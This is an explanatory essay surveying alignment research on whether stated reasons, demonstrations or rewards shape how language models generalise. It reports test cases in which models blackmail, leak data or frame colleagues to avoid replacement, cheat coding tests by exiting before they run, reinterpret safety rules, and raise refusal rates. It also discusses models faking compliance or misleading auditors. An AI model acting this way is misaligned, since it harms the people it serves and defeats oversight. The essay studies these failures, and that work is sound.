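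Researchers at Google DeepMind ran into this problem in 2026 while fine-tuning Gemini 3 Flash. To teach it when to act and when to ask, they generated conversations in which the assistant asked users to clarify vague requests. Each conversation was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?" The rules "ask when the request is vague" and "always ask" both fit the examples.

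Adding some clear requests would separate those two rules, just as one daytime email separated "P and U" from "sent at night". Broad principles such as honesty are harder to specify with examples, because nobody can list every situation in which they matter, so developers have also tried stating the reasons. A language model may use these reasons better than a small classifier can, because it already knows a lot about what the words refer to.

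### One set of demonstrations, two values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with deliberately ambiguous examples. A model spec is a document describing how a developer wants a model to behave. Their method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

The demonstrations expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things, because they value American things, or because they just like those cheeses. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the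 same cheese conversations.

The two models generalised differently. The first consistently preferred cheaper items in areas the cheese conversations never mentioned, such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese conversations.

This resembles the experiment of Lampinen and colleagues, in which explanations about colour, shape or texture determined which feature an agent used. Here, though, the reasons came in separate texts before the demonstrations, so nobody had to attach a reason to each example. The result is good evidence that stated reasons can settle which of several values a model learns. But the values were simple, and the model probably had no strong prior belief about what a taste for cream cheese implies.

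### From cheese to blackmail

Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent harms people to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data. The test was very different from the fine-tuning conversations, which were single exchanges without tools.

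The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a system with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist thought about impermanence.

For comparison, Li and colleagues used a version of deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI researchers published in 2024 that trains a model to reason through a written safety specification before answering. The full method has a fine-tuning stage and a reinforcement learning stage, in which the model produces its own responses and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. Li and colleagues based their comparison on only the first stage, fine-tuning on demonstrations that included a chain of thought.

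The table shows how often two open models, both with about 32 billion weights, took harmful actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with chain of thought | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The documents helped even when the demonstrations contained no chain of thought, and this combination did better than demonstrations with a chain of thought but no documents. However, the documents also gave the model extra training on the motives that the test provokes, so these figures alone don't show that the explanations caused the improvement.

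The advantage also depends on how many demonstrations a developer has. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens (words or parts of words) and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations for a similar result. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer without a chain of thought and ten times fewer with one. But with the largest sets of chain-of-thought demonstrations, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misalignment with or without the documents.

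At that point the test was too easy to tell them apart. The result suggests that many worked examples can teach much of what the documents teach. It does not show that examples of behaviour can replace reasons, because a chain of thought about the spec also contains reasons.

A further experiment separated the effect of explanations from the effect of added detail. It used three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and the third split them into many narrower rules. The two expanded specs were equally long, and the amount of training was the same for all three. Harmful actions were less common with either expanded spec than with the rules alone.

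The explanations had a clearer advantage against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with the more specific rules and 2% with the explanations. On Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. So reasons seem to make rules harder to reinterpret in this way, though they are not the only way to make rules generalise better.

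Another worry, raised in an online discussion of the work, is that a model that can already recognize that it is an AI in training might treat such documents as a description of what its developers want and merely play along. Training on the documents before the model has any concept of itself might avoid this. The cheese experiment used that order, but the email experiment started from models that had already learned to act as assistants. A low rate of harmful actions doesn't show whether a model accepts the reasons or is playing along.

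### Correct behaviour with better explanations

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared demonstrations that showed similar behaviour but explained it differently. They tested models from Anthropic, their employer. Their main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

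They first generated thousands of similar temptations and kept about 10,000 responses in which the assistant did not misbehave. Fine-tuning on these responses lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%, although every example showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test.

They then generated new responses with an extra instruction about values. The most effective instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI, act openly, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The researchers removed this instruction before training and kept only the resulting responses. These responses more often discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the chance to misbehave. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

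"Reasoning" here means the explanation the assistant gives the user for its choice. The researchers turned off extended thinking, Claude's separate chain of thought, in all of these datasets. The experiment therefore shows that training on explained choices changes behaviour, not that the explanations are faithful.

It also doesn't isolate the explanations. An instruction to be open and defer to humans can change a response's tone, what the assistant notices and what it offers to do, as well as its reasons. Dataset size doesn't explain the results, since the researchers found similar ones when they cut every dataset to 8,000 conversations. A cleaner test would replace the explanations with irrelevant ones and leave the actions unchanged, as Lampinen and colleagues did with their agents.

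The best dataset put the user, rather than the assistant, in a difficult position. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice improved the model as much as training on about 85 million tokens of the temptation data. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated test of its behaviour.

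This is harder to explain as imitation, because advising a person about a dilemma is quite different from facing one while operating a company's email. But the result depended on a further step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%, almost as bad as before training, even though the responses had already been written under an instruction to follow the constitution. So offering advice about ethics isn't enough. Either the reasons have to be good, or the rewriting improved something else.

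Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems that narrate the characters' reasons as well as their actions. Training on a large set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

They also improved training without new reasons, by adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety-training conversations, where the tools were of no use, and varying the background instructions. Models trained on this mixture improved faster on the temptation tests. More varied examples can therefore help correct what a model learns, as they did for the shortcuts in image and email classifiers.

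### A stated purpose for bad examples

Reasons can also limit what a model learns from bad examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then behaved badly in unrelated conversations, for instance by expressing hostility to humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. In a control experiment, the user asked for equally insecure code for an educational purpose, and the bad behaviour did not spread in the same way.

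The code was insecure in both cases, so the model's wider behaviour depended on what the context implied about why it was written. Without a legitimate purpose, the examples fit an assistant that means harm, but a legitimate purpose made them fit a helpful assistant too.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this observation into a method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out when they use the model. In a simple test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals, the model later answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

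For emergent misalignment, the instruction described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. It greatly reduced bad behaviour after training on insecure code, on examples of cheating at tasks, and even on unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow habit in each dataset. A similar instruction that described the model as a writer of code but didn't mention errors did not help, so the meaning of the instruction mattered.

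The loss suggests why this works. With cross-entropy, an example pushes up the score of its label in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that label. Suppose a language model gives "phishing" a probability of 0.1 for a harmless-looking email sent at night and labelled as phishing. The push is then 0.9. Adding an instruction to count night-time emails as phishing in this exercise might raise the probability to 0.9. The push would then fall to 0.1, so training on the email would change the model much less.

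Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a classifier whose training data contained a shortcut, in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on the shortcut would do badly.

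Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to rely on the shortcut. When the training instructions told the model to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance, it later relied on the shortcut much less. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Instructions that named an irrelevant concept, such as shoe size, worked much worse, and specific instructions worked better than vague ones.

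This result is directly relevant to classifiers because a sentence about why the labels followed a pattern changed which function the model learned, even though the labels stayed the same. The sentence named only the wrong reason for a rating, and the model could then draw a better rule from its existing knowledge of language. The method therefore works only if the developer knows about the shortcut and the model already has some idea of the task.

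The method can also be fragile. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning to agree with users' wrong answers. Changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. Tan and colleagues found that some later instructions could still bring out the unwanted trait, including one that only concerned the security of the model's code, so the trait may remain in the model, tied to certain contexts.

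### When documents contradict what a model has learned

Tan and colleagues worked mostly at universities and research organisations, whereas Kutasov and colleagues tested models made by their employer, Anthropic. Li and colleagues are also linked to Anthropic, through its staff and a fellowship programme, but they used open models from other companies. Tests by other groups have had more mixed results on how far stated reasons steer later learning.

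Jose and Stastny (2026), working with Redwood Research, asked in *Shallow Beliefs* whether documents could replace an inoculation instruction. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They gave Llama-3.3-70B programming problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. Models that learned to cheat also became more misaligned in unrelated situations. The inoculation instruction, which described cheating as acceptable in this setting, prevented this spread and confirmed an earlier result from Anthropic.

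Before the same training, they gave other copies of the model about 56,000 documents with a similar message, that reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The documents worked by ordinary measures, since these copies described reward hacking favourably, kept to this view when challenged, and approved more of their own cheating.

The model given the documents still became misaligned after learning to cheat, and more so than models that weren't given them. On a scale where higher means more misaligned, the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs with neither documents nor an inoculation instruction scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

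Another experiment used documents that linked reward hacking with consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. After models trained on these documents learned to cheat, they gave consequentialist answers to moral questions more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating alone made such answers much more common.

Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but, at this scale, cannot override an old one. Pretraining has presumably linked cheating with bad character, but not cream cheese with any particular value. They tested only one model and one training environment, and more or better documents might succeed. Still, the experiment gives strong reason not to judge a model by what it says. The model was able to state and defend the intended reason, yet later training still spread the behaviour that the reason was supposed to prevent.

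Inoculation instructions also have a mixed record. Jose and Stastny cite a 2026 replication by the UK AI Security Institute, which studied misalignment from reward hacking and found that the instructions had no measurable benefit on the models it tested.

Documents may also lose their effect during later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test on a model similar to o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well and explain why they avoided the alternative. Another trained on documents about systems that choose badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then trained on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks.

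The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. In more realistic conversations, good and bad documents usually led to similar results, and when the copies were tested as agents, none was clearly better than the others on average. The researchers had left out safety training on purpose, so there were no demonstrations of good conduct for the documents to explain. Li and colleagues got their best results from documents and demonstrations together, which may partly explain why the two studies' results differ.

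Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefit of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which supports what the documents teach, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical problems. It is therefore unclear whether the effect of stated reasons would last through long training unrelated to them.

Google DeepMind has come closest to replicating both Anthropic methods on another company's leading models. Its researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about desirable traits and on conversations that showed them. The conversations improved results on all four safety tests, and the documents improved results on most of them. But the team spent many weeks trying documents without success, and early versions of the model could list the traits without reliably showing them in conversation. The team's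 update is informal. It compares models with and without the new data but doesn't compare explained behaviour with unexplained behaviour, so it supports the methods more than the claim that they work because of the reasons.

### Rewarding good conduct

The main evidence that models can generalise well without stated reasons comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations about subjects such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation tested one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or caution about irreversible harm, and came with criteria for a good response. The model learned from scores based on these criteria, not from explanations of why the traits matter.

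The table compares three versions of this training with a model that received the same amount of ordinary training.

| What replaced 5% of the data | Result |
|---|---|
| Conversations on all subjects, reward for beneficial traits | Better on 44 of 53 tests |
| Health conversations only, reward for beneficial traits | Better on 17 of 19 tests of other subjects |
| Conversations on all subjects, reward for general helpfulness | No significant gain on any of 10 tests |

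The health-only model showed the widest transfer. On programming problems that it could pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, although its new training data contained only health conversations. The model rewarded for general helpfulness received the same conversations as the first model, so the gains came from what the researchers rewarded, not from the choice of subjects.

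Some of the improvement reflected greater caution. The model refused 23.9% of requests in the safety tests, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when cases where either model refused were excluded. It also improved on 14 of 16 tests built from real users' conversations, so it is less likely to have merely learned to recognise artificial tests. OpenAI was again testing its own models, partly with unpublished tests.

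These results count against the claim that a language model must read or write human reasons to generalise well. They are weaker evidence for learning from bare labels, because the scores depend on detailed criteria. In one example, a user asks about a medical study that the assistant had cited but cannot verify. The criteria require the assistant to withdraw the claim clearly, avoid invented references and separate the evidence for two different diseases. A score on these points carries much more human judgement than "good" or "bad", and is closer to the concept labels that Koh and colleagues used for birds. Several of the traits also reward the assistant for being open about its uncertainty and reasoning, so high-scoring responses may contain the kind of explanation that Kutasov and colleagues put into their demonstrations.

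The two approaches may therefore differ less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues mention that they also used their own prompts for reinforcement learning with suitable rewards, with effects similar to those of fine-tuning on written responses. If so, a developer can convey what it means by good conduct through either explained demonstrations or a carefully designed reward.

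## What if human reasons are wrong, incomplete or too weak for the task?

A model that decides by human reasons also inherits their faults. One of the reasons that narrowed the email filter to a single function was "mail from a known sender is safe". If an attacker takes over a colleague's account and asks for a password, this reason is wrong, and a filter that follows it lets the message through.

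People make mistakes even when the rules are clear. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first major mistake in solutions to school arithmetic problems. The researchers had to discard about 20% of the data because some annotators often disagreed with others and some problems were ambiguous.

A reason can also be true but leave out something the expert used. Suppose the person who labelled the emails noticed odd phrasing but mentioned only the password and the sender. A filter restricted to the stated reason would do worse than the person. Beth Barnes suggests in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021) that explaining how to recognise dog breeds is probably much harder than teaching someone with examples.

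Labels can expose a mistaken reason or supply what an incomplete one omits, but for other tasks annotators can't write down a reason at all, because nobody knows it. Barnes doubts that instructions about how proteins fold could be made understandable to a person, since human vision and intuition are of little help there.

### The case for supervising reasoning

For models that work in steps, developers can score each step (process supervision) or only the result (outcome supervision). Scoring only the result is much like label-only training, while scoring the steps depends on people knowing what good reasoning looks like.

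In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), the research organisation Ought argued for supervising the steps an AI system takes to reach its result. Ought points out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. It wants people to be able to trust AI systems for the same kind of reason. For example, a system that reviews medical studies could clarify the question, search for papers, check each study's design and combine the results. People would demonstrate or judge each step.

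Ought identifies two main problems with training on results. Some results arrive too late to train on, such as the effects of a policy over several decades. And a capable system trained on results may learn to make the measurements look good instead of achieving what people want, for instance by tampering with sensors.

The essay also concedes that training a whole system on its results can almost always improve any single measure. Such training changes the parts until they lose their separate meanings, as joint training did to some concept scores. In vision and language processing, systems trained on results have replaced more structured ones.

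### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes criticises process-based supervision in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*. His first reaction was that Ought's case for it confused the plan, which is to score the steps a system writes down, with the hope that nothing else important happens between those steps.

His detailed criticism concerns a version by Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, in which the system thinks without access to the outside world and then proposes its next action. People sometimes audit a proposal and score how good it looks, without carrying it out. Training never uses the real consequences of an action, so it can't directly reward the system for gaining money or influence.

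Byrnes agrees that this solves the narrow problem it addresses, but he expects the system to learn to persuade its auditors, and even to mislead them where they can't check. It may also acquire long-term goals, because a system with goals for a project's future will often propose steps auditors like.

Byrnes also expects a large loss in performance. Suppose a system designing an aircraft proposes asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel bolts. To reward this proposal for the right reason, an auditor would have to recognise it as better than perhaps a million similar ones, which could require redoing much of the project. The auditor would also reject good actions that people don't understand. Byrnes's example is move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, a strong move in a style that human teachers would have corrected.

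Byrnes says the penalty might be zero or negative for the systems of the time, and he worries that he has missed good counterarguments. His objection about auditors applies to any training on human reasons, because a model can learn only the reasons that the people scoring it recognise as good.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step.

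One model learned to imitate human-written solutions. Another started from five worked examples. It generated 96 solutions to each training problem, trained on those that reached the right answer, and repeated these two steps several times. The researchers also trained reward models, which score solutions. An outcome reward model learns from whether the final answer was right, and a process reward model learns from people's judgements of the steps.

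In the table, each model wrote 96 solutions to a test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model helped choose one.

| Model trained on | Solution chosen with | Wrong answers | Wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Correct answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
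| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Outcome reward model's choices | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Training on correct answers gave nearly as many right answers as training on human solutions, with one to four tokens of supervision per problem instead of hundreds, but more of those right answers had wrong reasoning behind them. The size of this gap is uncertain. The error rate of 19.8% for training on answers would be 7.9% if both raters had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough. Some of the errors may also be garbled language rather than bad arithmetic. In the printed example, the calculation is correct but the model writes that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day".

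The last row shows that good reasoning didn't require people to judge any steps. The outcome reward model's scores agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer.

They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to the right answer. In the X-ray collections, by contrast, relying on a side marker gave the right answer almost every time. They recommend outcome supervision where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process supervision elsewhere. But process supervision needs people who understand the task. A program can learn to lay out a computer chip from measurements of power use and area, for example, while judging each design decision would take detailed expert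 knowledge.

### Judging each step

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) found a clearer advantage for process supervision. It used a harder collection of problems, MATH, and far more human judgements. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a model. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers' judgements at least 75% of the time on a screening test.

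The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps with a probability of 0.95 each give a score of about 0.60. When the model picked one of many solutions to each of 500 test problems, its pick had the right answer 78.2% of the time, much more often than an outcome reward model's pick. On recent school science and mathematics exams, its picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

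The researchers had trained the two reward models on different solutions, so they ran a fairer comparison with smaller models, all trained on the same solutions. The large process reward model supplied the labels in place of humans. Process supervision gave better results at every amount of data.

For a correct solution, outcome labels and step labels carry the same information. For a wrong one, an outcome label shows only that it contains a mistake, while step labels show where the first mistake is. Lightman and colleagues think this explains the advantage of step labels. They also suggest that Uesato and colleagues found similar results for the two methods because the Uesato study had few step labels.

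The labellers only had to recognise good reasoning steps, not write them. People can sometimes recognise a good step that they could not have thought of, so relying on human judgement is less limiting than imitating human solutions. It still fails for steps that nobody can assess.

Lightman and colleagues trained a reward model on step labels but did not use it to train the model that wrote the solutions. They therefore didn't test whether a model rewarded for each step would learn to reason well or only to write steps that score well. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) goes further than their experiment supports when it describes the method as training a model to produce reasoning "that is endorsed by humans".

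### DeepSeek-R1 and rewards for correct answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed how much a model can learn without human judgements of its reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and logic problems. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning and answer were in the required format, but not on the content of the reasoning.

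For each question, the model wrote 16 responses with rewards r₁ to r₁₆. Training made response i more or less likely according to its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four responses are correct and earn 1 while the other twelve earn 0, each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Each response's advantage applies to all of its steps, so a bad step in a correct response also becomes more likely.

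R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, above the human competitors' average. The model began to write longer solutions, check its work and try alternatives, although nobody had rewarded this directly. DeepSeek argues that imitating people would have limited the model, because human solutions often leave out reflection and checking.

DeepSeek also avoided learned reward models for these problems, because the model being trained can learn to exploit their mistakes. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company abandoned process reward models because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

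R1-Zero's base model had already trained on a large amount of mathematical text and code, including many examples of reasoning and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning could select and strengthen patterns already in the base model, so R1-Zero did not learn to reason from correct answers alone.

The answers also carried more information than a classifier's labels. Guessing gets a yes/no label right half the time but almost never gets the numerical answer to a competition problem right. A bad method is therefore much less likely to get full marks in mathematics than in email filtering.

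R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. The first version scored only 59.0% on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples, but further training brought the final model to 79.8%. A reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

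Later reasoning models have also gained much of their ability from rewards for answers that a program can check. This is strong evidence against the claim that human reasons are necessary for high accuracy on such problems. The evidence is weaker for tasks like writing, where no reliable check exists. For those, DeepSeek used human-annotated data and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps, because the model exploited the learned reward when trained on it for longer.

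### Step-level supervision in 2026

Researchers still develop process reward models, but now often derive the step labels from final answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human work as the central challenge. In one common method, a model continues from a given step many times, and the step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. If six of eight succeed, the step scores 0.75. A wrong step can still score well if the model usually corrects it later. According to the survey, automatic labels can be worse than human ones, but are more reliable when only those on which several methods agree are kept.

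Outcome labels can also teach a model to check steps. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to judge each step of a solution and then predict whether the final answer was right. The reward depended only on this prediction, but better checks of the steps tended to make the prediction more accurate. A model with 4 billion weights, trained on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels, did well on a standard test of finding wrong steps. This supports Uesato and colleagues' earlier finding about outcome reward models.

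Other methods combine the two kinds of label. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a small number of step labels to teach a model to recognize when a solution goes wrong and when a later step repairs it. It then uses outcome labels, which are easier to collect, to check the state at the end of the solution.

Rewarding steps during training remains risky. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a reward model favours plausible steps over valid ones, the model it trains may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *VeriGate* (2026) advises against relying mainly on learned step scores. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing them with programs that check each step against fixed rules, but this is possible only where someone can write such rules.

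*PRO-Step* (2026) notes that most of this work concerns formal reasoning. That paper extends step-level supervision to answering questions with retrieved documents, and *BioPRM* (2026) extends it to laboratory procedures in biology. The field is active, but step-level supervision usually supplements outcome rewards rather than replacing them.

Step labels derived from answers also lack the safety benefit that Ought wanted, because a shortcut or trick that leads to a high-scoring result will get a good label too. Since 2025, Karnofsky's version of process supervision has also been called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". *MONA* specifies that people's approval of an action must not depend on what happens after it, and explicitly excludes step rewards derived from outcomes.

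### Imitative generalisation

Neither kind of supervision is enough when people can't judge the reasoning and no program can check the answer. Imitative generalisation, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2020, is meant for such cases. Christiano considers a network's built-in bias toward some functions over others to be the wrong one, and the method aims to replace it with a human preference. Barnes explains the method with a deliberately simple example.

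The task is to identify dog breeds in photographs, but the people available don't know all the breeds. Every husky in the labelled photographs, D, is on snow, but some huskies in the new, unlabelled photographs, D′, are on grass. A network trained on D might learn that white pixels in the lower half of the image mean "husky", and then miss the huskies on grass.

Instead of training such a network and trusting it on D′, imitative generalisation searches for a text z, a set of instructions for labelling the photographs. The best z has the highest value of

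log P(z) + sum over (x, y) in D of log P(y | x, z)

P(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions before seeing the labelled data. P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person would give photograph x the label y if they took the instructions as true. The first term favours sensible instructions, and the second favours instructions that lead people to the known labels.

One candidate for z describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another describes it as an image with many white pixels at the bottom. Both lead people to the right labels in D, so the second term is the same for both. The choice therefore depends on the first term, which favors the dog description because people find it much more plausible that a breed's name refers to the dog than to the snow.

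People can't score every candidate on every photograph, so the method uses models to imitate their judgements. The full procedure has four steps:

1. People compare candidate instructions for plausibility, and compare possible labels for a photograph given some instructions. Models learn to predict both kinds of judgement.
2. A search uses these models to find the z with the highest total. As the search moves to new candidates, people judge those too, and the models train on the new judgements.
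3. People receive the best z and use it to label a random sample of the new photographs in D′.
4. A final model learns from these labels and labels the rest of D′.

The final model trains on and classifies photographs from the same collection, so it doesn't have to generalise from snow to grass. People make that generalisation in the third step, when they read that a husky looks like a wolf and then recognise a husky on a lawn.

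The formula also allows evidence to outweigh a mistaken human belief. Suppose people find one set of instructions 10,000 times more plausible than another, so the first has a lead of ln(10,000), or about 9.2. If each correct label has a probability of 0.8 under the first set and 0.9 under the second, each labelled photograph reduces the lead by ln(0.9/0.8), or about 0.118. After 79 photographs, the second set is ahead. This is a weakness when a shortcut predicts the labels better than the intended rule, because with enough labels the shortcut will overtake the rule.

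Imitative generalisation differs from asking a model for an explanation alongside its answer, where the two can follow unrelated rules. The instructions, z, get a good score only if people who follow them arrive at the known labels. People using z, or a model that imitates them, also label the new photographs, so no separate hidden rule produces the answers while z describes them.

### Why it remains a proposal

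Barnes calls the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm. For real dog photographs, it would be simpler to give people a guide to the breeds. The method is needed when no guide exists and people can't work one out from the data, but then the best z may be too large for anyone to read. Even for images, writing down everything a vision network has learned would take an extremely long text.

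AI systems might help people use a long text z. In one approach, called debate, two systems argue about the right answer and quote short passages from it, so a person has to judge only those passages. This depends on the systems finding the relevant parts and on people recognising the better argument.

Alternatively, z could be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. A blind person could then label photographs by checking whether the parts for fluffy coats and pointed ears respond, without calculating anything from the pixels. But the notes might be wrong. If someone attached the note "detects huskies" to a part that detects snow, the annotated network would fit D just as well. The plausibility score has to be lower when a note is wrong, so people must understand the network well enough to notice that ears and fur have no effect on its "husky" part.

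Judging the plausibility of a long text is also difficult, because plausibility depends on the whole of z and nobody can read all of it. A person who sees a few pages at a time may find each page reasonable and miss a contradiction between pages that are far apart.

The method must also compete with ordinary training, which uses gradient descent. There is no direct equivalent of gradient descent for choosing words in a text. People could suggest candidates and a model could learn to imitate their suggestions, though this might miss ideas that people would never have. If z has to contain everything a network could learn from the data, it may end up as large as the network and as hard to understand, but keeping z short enough to read may make the method perform worse than a network that uses patterns no person can describe.

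A related practical method stores what a system learns as readable instructions. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), one language model attempts tasks while another reads the attempts and their rewards and proposes better instructions. If cheating earns reward, the instructions should come to recommend it in plain English that a person can read. One commenter on the post found the method very similar to imitative generalisation. But the search keeps the instructions that earn the most reward, without scoring how plausible a person finds them, and a language model follows them instead of a human.
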